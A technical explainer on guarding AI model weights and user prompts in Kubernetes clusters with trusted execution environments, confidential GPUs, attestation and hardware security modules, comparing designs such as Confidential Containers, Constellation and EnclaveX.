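# Protecting AI models and data on Kubernetes with trusted execution environments and hardware security modules

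## What Kubernetes, trusted execution environments and hardware security modules do

Kubernetes is open-source software for running programs across a group of machines. An operator specifies which programs should run and how many copies of each, and Kubernetes starts them, restarts them when they fail and replaces them when a machine goes down. Many organisations use it to serve AI models. Whoever administers the machines can normally read everything in their memory. For an AI service, that includes the text users send and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced and the expensive part of the model.

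Two kinds of hardware can narrow that access. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer isolated by hardware so that the operating system cannot read the memory inside it. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them.

A customer may want to run a language model on its own Kubernetes machines so that its documents and prompts never leave the premises. If the model has 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, its weights fill 140 GB. The company that trained the model wants the sale but does not want the customer's administrators to steal the weights. According to NVIDIA, AI labs usually avoid this problem by keeping the weights in-house and selling access over the internet, while business customers would rather process their data on machines they control.

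The usual protection is a contract. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters from a company that works in this field, points out that a licence cannot stop a sufficiently privileged insider from copying the files. Some labs are looking for stronger protection. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives the security of model weights as one of two main reasons for making data readable only inside servers that can prove they are trustworthy.

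### One pod, from request to running process

A container is a program packaged with the files and libraries it needs, which runs partially isolated from other programs on the machine. Kubernetes schedules containers in pods. Kubernetes' *Pods* defines a pod as the smallest deployable unit, consisting of one or more containers that always run together on one machine and share a network address. In the example, the pod holds one container with an inference server, the program that loads the weights and answers prompts. Pods run on machines called nodes. The control plane is the set of services that determine which pods run where and with what settings. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* calls the control plane and its nodes together a "cluster".

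To create the pod, the customer's operator sends a deployment request to the API server, the control plane's entry point. The request specifies the container image, the number of copies, the GPUs and memory each copy needs, and the storage volume that holds the weights. The API server records this in etcd, the cluster's database.

Suppose the model company had encrypted the weights and the customer had put the decryption key in a Secret, the Kubernetes object meant for passwords and keys. According to Kubernetes' own guidance, etcd stores Secrets unencrypted by default, and their base64 encoding adds no confidentiality. An administrator who can read etcd therefore has the key. So does anyone with permission to create pods in the same namespace (a named subdivision of the cluster). Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* explains that this permission also lets them mount the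 namespace's Secrets and storage volumes. An engineer with that permission could start a second pod, attach the volume and copy the 140 GB of weights.

Next, a controller creates the pod from the template in the request, and the scheduler assigns it to a node with enough free resources. An administrator of the control plane can already change what will run, before any weights have moved. Clusters can pass each new object through add-ons called admission webhooks. Whoever controls these webhooks can read every new object and, through some webhooks, rewrite it. A rewritten pod might include an extra container that sends the weights elsewhere.

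On the chosen node, an agent called the kubelet has the container runtime fetch the image and start the container. The inference server then reads the weights from the volume. If the weights are stored unencrypted, anyone who runs the storage can copy them. Through the kubelet's own interface, an administrator can also read pods' logs and execute commands in every container on the node. According to the Kubernetes project, direct calls to this interface bypass the cluster's audit log, and the "get" permission on a node's proxy, which looks read-only, is enough to run commands. A command run inside the inference container can open the weight files.

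Once the server has copied the weights into GPU memory, it waits for work. From then on, an administrator with root access (full control of the node's operating system) can read the weights from memory without any Kubernetes permission. *Security Model*, published by the AI company Cohere, describes the infrastructure provider in a conventional deployment as able to read "anything in host memory".

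A user's prompt travels to a load balancer or similar gateway at the edge of the cluster under TLS, the encryption used by secure websites. In a typical production cluster, as Asad and colleagues describe, the gateway decrypts the request and forwards it to a pod. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* states that traffic between pods is unencrypted by default. An administrator could therefore read the prompt at the gateway, on the internal network, in the server's memory, and in any log the server writes.

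The Kubernetes documentation recommends narrower permissions for most of these openings. Narrower permissions are a sound defense against a developer with too much access, but they do little in the example, where the person to keep out is the one who grants permissions.

### Why a container does not keep the host out

On Linux, a container is one or more ordinary processes to which the kernel (the core of the operating system) gives a restricted view of the machine. Features called namespaces limit which files, processes and network connections the container can see, and cgroups limit how much processor time and memory it can use. All the containers on a node share one kernel. The kernel has to manage their memory in order to run them, so whoever controls the kernel can read that memory. Containers were not designed to protect their contents from the machine they run on.

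Containers only weakly protect tenants, the different teams or customers who share a node, from each other. A program that breaks out of its container and becomes root on the host can see everything the administrator can. Attackers can break out through a flaw in the kernel or in a privileged helper program on the host.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the host's GPUs, is such a helper, and AI clusters commonly depend on it. In July 2025 NVIDIA disclosed a vulnerability in it, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, by the security researchers who found the flaw, traces it to a setup step that ran with high privileges on the host but accepted settings from the container's image. A malicious image could use those settings to run its code as root on the host. The researchers wrote that an attacker could then steal or manipulate the data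 and proprietary models of every other customer on the same hardware. All toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 contained the flaw, though some older ones only in one mode of operation, and version 1.17.8 fixed it. In an assessment dated 18 July 2025, included in MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-23266*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation and a "total" technical impact.

The same researchers had disclosed a similar escape in the same toolkit the year before. They advise assuming that such flaws exist and putting at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation, between tenants. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer with its own operating system and kernel, run by a program on the host called a hypervisor. An attacker who takes over one virtual machine's kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the other virtual machines. But the administrator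 can still read all of an ordinary virtual machine's memory through the hypervisor.

### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers classify data by what is happening to it. The 140 GB file is data at rest while stored on a disk and data in transit while crossing a network. A prompt travelling between the user and the cluster is also data in transit. Data in use is what a processor is working on and what is held in memory for that work.

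Established cryptography protects data well in the first two states. Swiss NCSC's *Confidential computing* (2025), a technology brief from Switzerland's cybersecurity centre, identifies protecting data during processing as the remaining challenge, especially when someone else manages the machine. An ordinary processor can multiply only unencrypted numbers, so the inference server has to decrypt the weights before using them. They then stay decrypted in memory for as long as the service runs, which may be months. If the key is stored nearby, disk encryption protects against little besides theft of the disk. Datadog Security Labs gives the example of a Kubernetes database whose encryption key is on the same node, where an attacker with access to the node can take both.

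Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, protects data in use without relying on hardware protections. It does not by itself show that the machine performed the right computation, and it still requires far too much computation to serve a model of this size at normal speed. The practical option is to use protections built into the processor.

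### Trusted execution environments

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, describes a TEE as an environment that prevents people and programs outside it from reading or altering the data inside, and from replacing or modifying the code. Those outside include the host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators.

Intel's SGX, the best-known early design for servers, protected only part of a program, so developers had to split their software into trusted and untrusted parts. It also lacked support for GPUs. A confidential virtual machine, which is a whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE, suits a model server better. The main server versions are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, so an administrator who copies that memory gets ciphertext. The software inside, called the guest,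 runs without changes to its source code. Since the weights and prompts also pass through GPU memory, Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* stresses that protecting the main processor is not enough. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode to address this.

The open-source project Confidential Containers lets Kubernetes run each pod inside its own confidential virtual machine, so the pod no longer shares the host's kernel. NVIDIA bases its reference design on this project. As in the example, one of the uses NVIDIA lists is keeping proprietary weights in a customer's data centre where the customer's administrators cannot access them.

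Besides isolation, the model company needs a way to check remotely that the customer's server is running a real TEE and not an imitation, which measurement and attestation provide. As the guest starts, the hardware computes a measurement, a cryptographic digest of the software loaded into the guest. Changing a single byte of that software changes the digest. Attestation is a signed report that contains the measurement and details such as the processor model and firmware version. The signing key traces back to the processor's manufacturer, so software on the host cannot forge the report. The model company compares the measurement with the values it has approved.

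Attestation shows which code is running, but not whether that code is safe. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference software and applications that log users' prompts among the dangers that the hardware does not remove. The hardware protections can also fail. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, attackers and researchers have regularly bypassed them over the past ten years, and vendors exclude physical attacks from what they promise to withstand. That exclusion is a problem in the example because the servers are in the customer's own building.

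### Hardware security modules and key management services

An HSM has a much narrower function. *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as a physical device that safeguards and manages cryptographic keys and performs cryptographic processing. An application sends the device a short piece of data to encrypt, decrypt or sign and gets back the result, while the key stays inside the device. The casing resists tampering or shows signs of it. Government standards, such as FIPS 140-2 and its successor 140-3 in the United States, set requirements that a manufacturer can have a laboratory check.

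Most applications use a key management service rather than calling an HSM directly. The service creates keys, checks who may use which one and records each use. Many of these services keep their most important keys in HSMs. Cloud companies offer key management too, but a customer who uses it has to trust the cloud company with the keys. ANSSI points out that bringing one's own key does not change this, since the cloud company still handles the key.

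### Why the two go together

The HSM could not run the model. A dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every step, reads roughly all of its weights to generate each token (a word or part of a word) for a single user. At ten tokens a second, that is 1.4 TB of weights every second. GPUs can move data at that rate, but an HSM handles signatures and short messages. Keeping the weights encrypted in ordinary memory and having the HSM decrypt them piece by piece would not help either, because the administrator could read each piece once it was decrypted.

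A confidential virtual machine has the memory and the GPUs, but it starts every time without a long-lived secret. The host copies the guest's software image into memory before passing it to the TEE, so the host can read the image, and any key hidden in it would be exposed to the administrator. ANSSI concludes that the secret must come from outside after the guest has started, and only once the party that supplies it has checked the attestation.

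The processor could instead bind a key to one machine, an option ANSSI mentions. This is awkward on Kubernetes, which treats pods as disposable. When a node fails, a controller creates a replacement pod on another node, where a key bound to the old machine is useless. A key stored elsewhere can be used on any node that runs the model and passes the check.

The model company encrypts the weights with a data key, and the HSM then encrypts the data key with a wrapping key that never leaves the device. The customer's storage holds only ciphertext. When the pod's confidential virtual machine starts, it sends its attestation evidence to a key broker, which compares it with the approved values. If they match, the broker obtains the unwrapped data key and sends it to the guest, which decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the host "can run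 the service, but it cannot read the model". With a 256-bit data key, the HSM has to process only 32 bytes, while the guest decrypts 140 GB of weights.

Even when the model runs in a TEE, an HSM keeps the wrapping key from an attacker who breaks into the guest and gets the model's data key. The Confidential Computing Consortium, which promotes TEEs, argues that key management software inside a TEE reaches security comparable to a traditional HSM, at lower cost and with fewer limits on scale. But that software also starts without a secret, so it needs a root key from somewhere else after each restart. If it runs on the same make of processor as the model, one flaw in that processor could expose both the model's data key and the keys above it.

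When ANSSI published its paper in October 2025, it knew of no available HSM that could check a confidential virtual machine's attestation itself. Instead, the broker decides whether the guest is genuine, and the HSM unwraps the data key for any client with the right credentials. Anyone who controls the broker can have the data key sent to a machine of their choosing, so letting the customer's administrators run the broker is a poor idea.

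## Deciding whom to exclude and where to draw the boundary

A confidential virtual machine protects its contents from people outside it, but much less from people who can run commands inside it. The model company and its customer therefore need to agree on who may see what before they choose a design.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI lab Anthropic, distinguishes three parties. The model owner wants to hide the model's weights and architecture from the other two. The data owner wants to hide the prompts and answers from the other two. The infrastructure operator, which runs the machines, wants to be able to assure both owners that it cannot see the model or the data. A system can hide the model without hiding the data, or the reverse.

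The hardware maker is a fourth party. The other three must trust it, even though it doesn't need to see weights or prompts.

One company often has several roles. Asad and colleagues point out that in a public cloud, the company that installs the machines usually runs the hypervisor too. They distrust that company as hypervisor operator but trust it not to attack the chips physically. That trust may be reasonable for a cloud provider with guarded buildings and many customers to lose. It is much harder to justify in the running example, where the customer holds the keys to the server room.

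| | A lab's weights in a rented cloud | Weights shipped to a customer's cluster | Prompts hidden from the service provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner may see | Weights, and users' prompts unless the service hides them too | Weights only, unless the customer shares more | Weights only |
| Data owner may see | Its own prompts and answers | Its own prompts and answers | Its own prompts and answers |
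| Infrastructure operator may see | Encrypted data, and the size and timing of traffic | Encrypted weights; as data owner, also prompts and answers | Encrypted data, and the size and timing of traffic |
| Model owner must trust | Hardware makers, the key broker, the cloud's physical security | Hardware makers, the key broker, the customer's physical restraint | The same as in a rented cloud, if the weights are secret |
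| Data owner must trust | The lab | The model company's code, within limits the customer sets on its network access | Hardware makers, the attested code, whoever approves its measurements, physical security |

In all three cases, the hardware maker sees neither weights nor prompts. The operator has to run a guest it cannot inspect and relies on its hypervisor to contain that guest.

The middle column matches NVIDIA's reference design. According to NVIDIA's *Scope*, this design also keeps the customer's data, outputs and telemetry from the model provider unless the customer allows access. Eckert's *Our strategic shift in confidential Kubernetes* gives an example of the right-hand column, Privatemode, an AI service that Edgeless Systems runs on machines from the cloud company Scaleway. The service is designed to keep users' prompts from both companies, and users verify the inference software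 by attestation before sending anything. Eckert also cites the specification for Germany's electronic health records, which requires that even the company operating the system cannot read patients' data.

NVIDIA adds another party, the key-release authority, which decides which measurements count as approved and configures the HSM. By default, it has no administrative rights over the cluster. A dishonest employee there could approve a rigged image, which the hardware would then protect just as it would the real one. The companies can agree on signed software, permitted network connections, logging rules and the conditions for releasing the key without necessarily showing each other their source code, though NVIDIA expects some high-security customers to ask for a source review or an outside audit as well.

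### What the technique does not try to stop

The customer's administrators can still turn the service off by deleting the pod, blocking its network or refusing to schedule it. In the example, this mostly hurts the customer, which has paid for the model, so the model company can accept that risk. A lab that rents machines to serve the public has more to lose if the operator shuts its service down.

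Attackers can still exploit bugs in the workload. If a malformed prompt lets an attacker take over the inference server, the attacker's commands run inside the protected memory and can read the weights. The attestation report would still look correct because it was made at start-up, before the attack.

Encrypted memory also does not prevent distillation, in which someone sends a model many prompts and trains a second model on the responses. The usual defence is to limit how many requests each account can make and look for suspicious patterns. A lab can do this at its own gateway, but in the example the customer runs the gateway and issues the accounts. The model company would have to build any limit into the attested server. A limit that allows a customer's ordinary heavy use may also allow distillation, so the licence still has to cover it.

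### How RAND rates confidential computing

Whether the remaining protection is enough depends on the attacker. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, in *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five security levels for attackers of increasing ability. Level 5 should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND placed confidential computing in Level 4, which also concerns state-backed attackers, and attached three conditions:

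- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the TEE and stays there.
- The TEE runs only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's responses.

The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that the technology was a strategic next step for protecting weights. But in mid-2024 RAND called it "not production-ready" and noted that confidential GPUs lacked physical protection. For Level 5, RAND recommended developing HSM-like devices with an interface specialised for machine learning.

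The example would not meet the condition on physical attacks. It also would not meet the condition on keys as RAND words it, because the guest receives the data key from outside so that replacement pods can use it too. Any deployment that lets Kubernetes replace pods freely has to depart from that wording and instead protect the key in transit to the guest.

RAND's later guide to AI security lists products such as AMD SEV and Intel TDX in *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* without assigning them a level. RAND also includes hardware-based encryption at rest among its controls for model weights. The guide repeats a digital custody company's description of hardware enclaves as tamper-proof against physical access, but a model company should not rely on that description because processor vendors exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise.

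In 2024, RAND considered Level 5, its highest level, not yet achievable. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) states that operators can now build Level 5 facilities with proven technologies. The proposal uses strict partitioning, data diodes (links that carry data in only one direction) and formally verified protocols, and its summary does not mention TEEs. These facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

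A separate non-profit task force has drafted a Level 5 standard that is more specific about confidential GPUs. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) object that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the main processor's TEE for memory isolation and code verification. They want a GPU that can deny the host access on its own. They also warn that current products cannot stop an attacker from combining individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

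A model company that needs to protect its weights from such an attacker should not ship them to a customer's server room. The Kubernetes designs below are mostly built for the more modest aim of keeping out an administrator who has root access but no laboratory.

### From the whole cluster to a single process

The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. The designs differ mainly in how much of Kubernetes they include in it.

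Constellation, from Edgeless Systems, puts the whole Kubernetes cluster inside the boundary. Every node, including those of the control plane, runs as a confidential virtual machine, and one attestation covers the whole cluster. This excludes the cloud provider and protects even the cluster's database. But the cluster's administrators are inside the boundary and have access to every workload, and a user cannot verify a single workload separately. Eckert announced that Edgeless Systems had discontinued Constellation's development in favour of Contrast, its pod-level product. The code remains public, but the company no longer actively maintains it. Eckert has an interest in promoting Contrast, but these limitations follow from Constellation's design. A whole-cluster boundary still suits an organisation that trusts its own administrators and wants to exclude only its cloud provider.

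A narrower option is to protect each worker node and leave the control plane outside the boundary. C8s, the design by Asad and colleagues, offers this as an alternative to its default boundary, the pod. A plugin on the node checks every container image against a signed list before the container starts, so the node will refuse a rogue pod even if a hostile control plane requests it. Because this check happens only at startup, commands sent to a running container need a separate restriction.

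Pods on a protected node still share a kernel, so Asad and colleagues advise giving each tenant its own nodes. One tenant's pods benefit from sharing a node because several of them can use the same GPU. They cannot when each pod has its own confidential virtual machine, because confidential GPU mode ties the GPU, or a hardware partition of it, to one virtual machine.

#### Attesting one pod on a shared machine

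When pods share a confidential machine, the hardware's report describes the machine but does not identify which pod is answering a user. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents dstack-capsule, a system that adds this information.

Intel TDX keeps run-time measurements in registers that software can extend but not reset. Each extension computes

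new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ new data),

where SHA-384 is a hash function and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. If the node recorded every pod this way, a verifier would need the full history of pods on that node to make sense of the value. Dstack-capsule records only the lasting parts, including the configuration and public key of an agent that runs on the node. It then freezes the register for good, and from that point the node rejects new pods that ask for privileged access.

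Each report signed by the processor includes a 64-byte field that software can fill, and the agent uses this field to record the pod's identity. When a pod requests a report, the agent uses the guest's kernel to identify the pod. It then hashes together the pod's identifier, a digest of its full specification, a workload identifier and any data the caller supplied, and puts the result in the field. To verify the report, an outsider checks the processor's signature, the operating system's measurements and the node's boot record, then recomputes the pod's hash and compares it with the value in the field.

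The processor signs a value that the agent supplies and never measures the pod itself, so the proof is only as reliable as the agent. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a pod that claimed another pod's identifier got a report containing its own identifier. The frozen register did not change as they deployed 20 pods.

Dstack-capsule mainly saves memory. An extra idle pod used about 2 MB, compared with about 2,075 MB in Confidential Containers. Much of that difference may come from a default setting, since Red Hat's version of Confidential Containers gives each confidential machine 2,048 MB unless configured otherwise. The saving hardly matters for the 70-billion-parameter model, because 2,075 MB is about 1.5% of the size of its weights. Dstack-capsule also needs a modified kubelet, runs only on Intel TDX and does not yet attest GPUs, which rules it out for the example.

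#### One confidential machine per pod

Confidential Containers builds on Kata Containers, an open-source runtime that starts pods inside lightweight virtual machines. According to Red Hat, which sells a version for its OpenShift platform, the design excludes the host, the hypervisor and the cluster's operators from the trusted computing base. That base still includes the hardware, the guest's system software, the pod's own containers and the service that checks attestation and releases keys.

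The application does not have to change, but the pod's specification needs a line that selects the confidential runtime and an annotation called initdata. The initdata holds settings such as the key broker's address, the rules for acceptable images and the agent policy, which limits the commands the guest accepts. The attestation evidence covers the initdata, so if an administrator edits it, the evidence changes and the broker can refuse to release the key.

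The guest downloads container images itself, into a file system held in its own memory. The 2 GB memory default is too small for larger images, and their containers fail to start unless the operator raises the limit. Red Hat's sample configuration sets 48 GB.

Yang and colleagues object that Confidential Containers proves which operating system is running but not which container. The guest does fetch the image after the hardware has taken its launch measurement, but the initdata can restrict the guest to listed or signed images, so a verifier can establish what the guest is allowed to run. This is somewhat weaker than measuring the image, particularly if the signer has signed several versions, including an old one with a known flaw. Pinning the exact digest solves this problem, but the approved configuration must then change with each release.

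On a managed Kubernetes service, where the cloud company runs the control plane, the nodes may not support TEEs. The runtime can then request a separate confidential virtual machine from the cloud for each pod, an approach called peer pods. The existing nodes only handle scheduling and networking. Asad and colleagues report that this adds tens of seconds to each pod's start-up time, and they compare the daily work to running a fleet of virtual machines.

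#### A protected process inside the guest

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness that a virtual machine does not fix. If the guest accepts `kubectl exec`, the Kubernetes command for running programs inside a pod, an administrator can use it to work inside the protected memory.

EnclaveX therefore releases the decryption keys only to the AI application, not to the guest as a whole. A module in the guest's kernel, which the hardware measures at boot, hashes the application and signs the hash. An attestation service checks the hash against the owner's policy before sending the keys. EnclaveX also disables the kernel's memory-dumping features, so an administrator who gets into the guest cannot simply copy the application's memory. Applications run without modification.

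This barrier is weaker than one might expect of a "process-level TEE". In the configuration Schambach and colleagues tested, the software did not encrypt the application's memory separately from the rest of the guest. The guest's kernel still manages that memory, so an administrator who exploited a kernel flaw could presumably read it. Compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine, their benchmarks showed no measurable slowdown in inference and added about 15 milliseconds to an attestation time of 1.16 seconds. They did not report any attempts to break in. On their pre-production test machine, they also skipped one check of the processor's signed report and some of the GPU's measurements.

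If nobody needs to run commands in the guest, an agent policy that blocks them is a simpler solution to the problem EnclaveX addresses. A process-level barrier is more useful where administrators must keep some access, or as a second safeguard in case the policy contains a mistake.

| Design | Trusted computing base | Shut out | Managed Kubernetes | Changes it demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation: whole cluster | Processor, node images, control plane, all cluster components | Cloud provider and its other tenants, but not cluster administrators | No | A new cluster with its own tools; no longer actively maintained |
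| C8s, node option | Processor and GPU, node's guest system, certificate service, all pods on the node | Hypervisor, host system, control plane | Yes, where the service offers confidential nodes | A node image, a signed image list, encrypted connections between pods |
| dstack-capsule: shared machine, proof per pod | Processor, guest system, node agent, key service | Cloud operator, control plane; software barriers between pods | Not with standard nodes, because of the modified kubelet | A modified kubelet and a locked-down node; Intel TDX only |
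| Confidential Containers: one machine per pod | Processor and GPU, guest system, the pod's containers, attestation and key service | Host, hypervisor, cluster operators, other pods | Yes, through peer pods | Runtime setting, initdata, signed images, explicit memory size |
| EnclaveX: process inside the guest | Processor and GPU, guest kernel and its module, the application, attestation service | Also administrators who can run commands in the guest, if its kernel holds | Depends on whether the customer can supply the guest image | A custom guest kernel and a policy for each application |

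### Choosing a boundary

The choice comes down to a few questions, and the early ones eliminate the most options.

1. Who must not see the weights, and who must not see the prompts? If the cluster's administrators are on either list, a whole-cluster boundary is unsuitable.
2. Who can physically reach the machines? If an excluded party can, either move the machines to a building that someone else controls or accept a risk that only the contract covers.
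3. Do workloads whose owners distrust each other share machines? If so, give each pod its own confidential machine. A single tenant whose pods need to share GPUs can use the node as the boundary.
4. Does the cluster have nodes that support TEEs? A managed service without them requires peer pods.
5. Does anyone need to run commands inside the guest? If not, forbid them in the agent policy. If so, consider adding a process-level barrier.
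6. Who will run the key broker and approve measurements? It has to be someone whom the owner of the secret trusts.

In the running example, the model company wants to keep the customer's administrators from accessing the weights, so Constellation would be the wrong design even if it were still maintained. The deployment doesn't need peer pods, because the customer owns the machines and can install processors with TEE support. GPU sharing is also irrelevant, because each copy of the model needs at least two whole GPUs. The 140 GB of weights would almost fill the 141 GB of memory on one NVIDIA H200, leaving too little for the server to run.

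Confidential Containers, which runs each pod in its own confidential virtual machine, is the best fit. Drawing the boundary around the node could also work on dedicated nodes, but it would add the kubelet and every other pod on the node to the trusted computing base, with little benefit to the model company. The agent policy should block commands from the cluster, since the customer can operate the service without entering the guest.

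A customer with physical access to the servers may be able to extract the model weights by attacking the hardware. If the weights are valuable enough to motivate such an attack, the model company should ask for the servers to be kept in a third party's data centre, or decline to ship the weights. Otherwise it accepts the risk and relies on the licence.

The model company, or a third party it trusts, should run the key broker. The guest has to open an encrypted connection to that broker, and a malicious image could use it to leak the customer's prompts. The customer can limit this risk by allowing the connection only while the guest is starting, before it has received any prompts, and by blocking all other outbound traffic.

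## Preparing processors and GPUs, and the cost in speed

Confidential Containers needs a processor that encrypts a guest's memory and a GPU that accepts encrypted data from that guest. The customer should choose the GPU first, because it determines whether one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model fits on a single GPU or needs a whole server.

### How the processor keeps the hypervisor out

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX both encrypt memory in the memory controller on the processor chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, explains that each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key. The controller encrypts data leaving the chip with AES, a standard cipher, and decrypts it when it returns.

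Encryption alone would not be enough, because the hypervisor normally decides which physical memory each guest address maps to. It could rearrange ciphertext that it cannot read. For example, it might save the encrypted page (a 4 KB block of memory) that lists the guest's permitted network connections, wait for the guest to shorten the list, and then restore the old page, which would still decrypt correctly.

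SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records, for every page of physical memory, which guest owns the page and at which of the guest's addresses it belongs. The processor checks the table when a guest uses a page or when other software tries to write to one, and it blocks any access that does not match. The hypervisor can still take a page away and supply a new one, but the guest has to validate the new page before using it. If the guest has already validated that address, the need to do so again shows that something is wrong.

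In Intel's design, the address tables for private memory are kept by the TDX module, a program signed by Intel, instead of the hypervisor. The module runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot enter. The hypervisor can request that a page be added or removed, but the module will not assign one physical page to two guests, and a guest must accept each new page before using it. The module's records also take up memory, about 8 GB in a start-up log shown in a Lenovo Press server guide.

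Researchers have found flaws in both designs, so these protections depend on current firmware.

### From the guest to the GPU

The inference server decrypts the weights in the guest's private memory, but the GPU cannot read them there. The processor treats devices as untrusted and keeps them out of private memory. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the guest, therefore re-encrypts the weights with a session key it shares with the GPU. It places the ciphertext in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the guest, the GPU and the host can all reach. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

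The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret at start-up and derive keys from it for different purposes. Gu and colleagues counted 44 of these keys on an H100, 32 of them for the engines that copy data in and out. Each transfer advances a counter, so the GPU rejects old ciphertext if the host sends it again.

Normally the host's administrator can read and change a GPU's settings and memory through a range of addresses on the PCIe bus. In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks most of this access. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB control range of an H100, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the positions returned zero and 1,042 returned some other value. NVIDIA has not published what those positions contain, and the researchers asked it to.

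Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (2026), a design for making weights harder to steal from GPUs, states that Hopper and Blackwell, NVIDIA's two recent generations, restrict access to this memory but store the weights there unencrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) states that Blackwell added encryption. NVIDIA's release notes for its confidential GPUs (2025) mention encrypted memory traffic for one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, but not for another, the B200. The model company should assume that a B200 holds the weights unencrypted. To read them directly, an attacker would have to open the chip package and probe it, which could easily destroy the GPU.

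#### Links between GPUs

When a model spans several GPUs, the GPUs exchange intermediate results at every layer. They send these over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection, through switch chips on the same board.

Hopper GPUs do not encrypt NVLink traffic. Their multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, gives all eight GPUs and all four switches in a server to one virtual machine, so no other tenant can use the links, but someone who tapped the board could still read the traffic. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, which takes the switches out of the trusted computing base. Because the example's servers are in the customer's own building, where someone could tap them, this encryption is a good reason to choose Blackwell if the model has to span GPUs.

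### What the security study could confirm

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, studied one H100 in a server with AMD processors. They modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver to log its activity and copied the shared memory as a hostile host would. They found six routes data takes between the guest and the GPU.

The driver encrypts the content of each command on the route to the GPU's control processor, but not the headers around it. A hostile host could follow this activity, and might also reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the pointers to the next command. On a neighbouring route, transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than small ones, so their timing reveals something about their size. The driver signs its commands to erase freed GPU memory, which stops the host from altering them, but nothing protects the signal that an erasure has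 finished.

The researchers did not report recovering any weights or prompts, but they could not assess the route that carries them. That route is part of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and the relevant parts are closed source. The researchers saw CUDA fetch encryption keys and call encryption functions, but could not establish that all sensitive data passed through those functions. They rated both the secrecy and the integrity of the route as unknown. They also could not test the multi-GPU mode.

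A later performance study, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), fills part of the gap. Asad and Grunseid moved 8.25 GiB from a B200 to a guest and counted 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB, so the bulk data evidently arrived encrypted. The count is little evidence of whether smaller items, such as the settings for each GPU operation, were encrypted too, and the study did not include a security audit. A company that sends model weights to such a machine is still trusting NVIDIA's closed software.

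### Direct connections for trusted devices

Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO would remove the staging buffer. The guest checks a device's identity and firmware before admitting it to the trusted area. The device can then read the guest's private memory directly, while hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe link. This avoids the second round of software encryption and reduces the risk that a programmer leaves some data unprotected, the kind of mistake Gu and colleagues found.

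NVIDIA's GPUs do not work this way yet. According to Gu and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers with version 590 of the driver. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, contains the first support for link encryption and device authentication, and its developers plan to add the rest in later versions. For now, the customer should expect to use staging buffers.

### What NVIDIA supports

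Version 1.0.0 of the reference architecture, its first general release, came out in May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for that version require an AMD Milan or Genoa processor or an Intel Emerald Rapids or Granite Rapids processor. The host must run Ubuntu 25.10 with Linux 6.17 or later.

Ubuntu 25.10 stopped receiving updates in July 2026 because it is an interim release, supported for only nine months. According to NVIDIA's draft *Release Notes*, version 1.1.0 adds support for the long-term release Ubuntu 26.04 and the larger B300 GPU. A customer starting now should ask NVIDIA whether 1.1.0 is final. On OpenShift, Red Hat offers confidential GPUs only as a Technology Preview, mainly for Hopper.

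Every GPU on a host must be in confidential mode. An operator cannot reserve four of a server's eight GPUs for the protected model and use the others for ordinary work, so the customer needs dedicated servers. NVIDIA also sets these restrictions:

- A pod that uses several GPUs must take all the GPUs on the host.
- Operators cannot divide a GPU in confidential mode into smaller ones.
- Kata Containers must run directly on the physical host. A cluster whose nodes are themselves virtual machines does not qualify.
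- Network cards cannot write directly into GPU memory, which slows down any model spread over several servers.
- Production use requires a paid licence, although research and trials are free.

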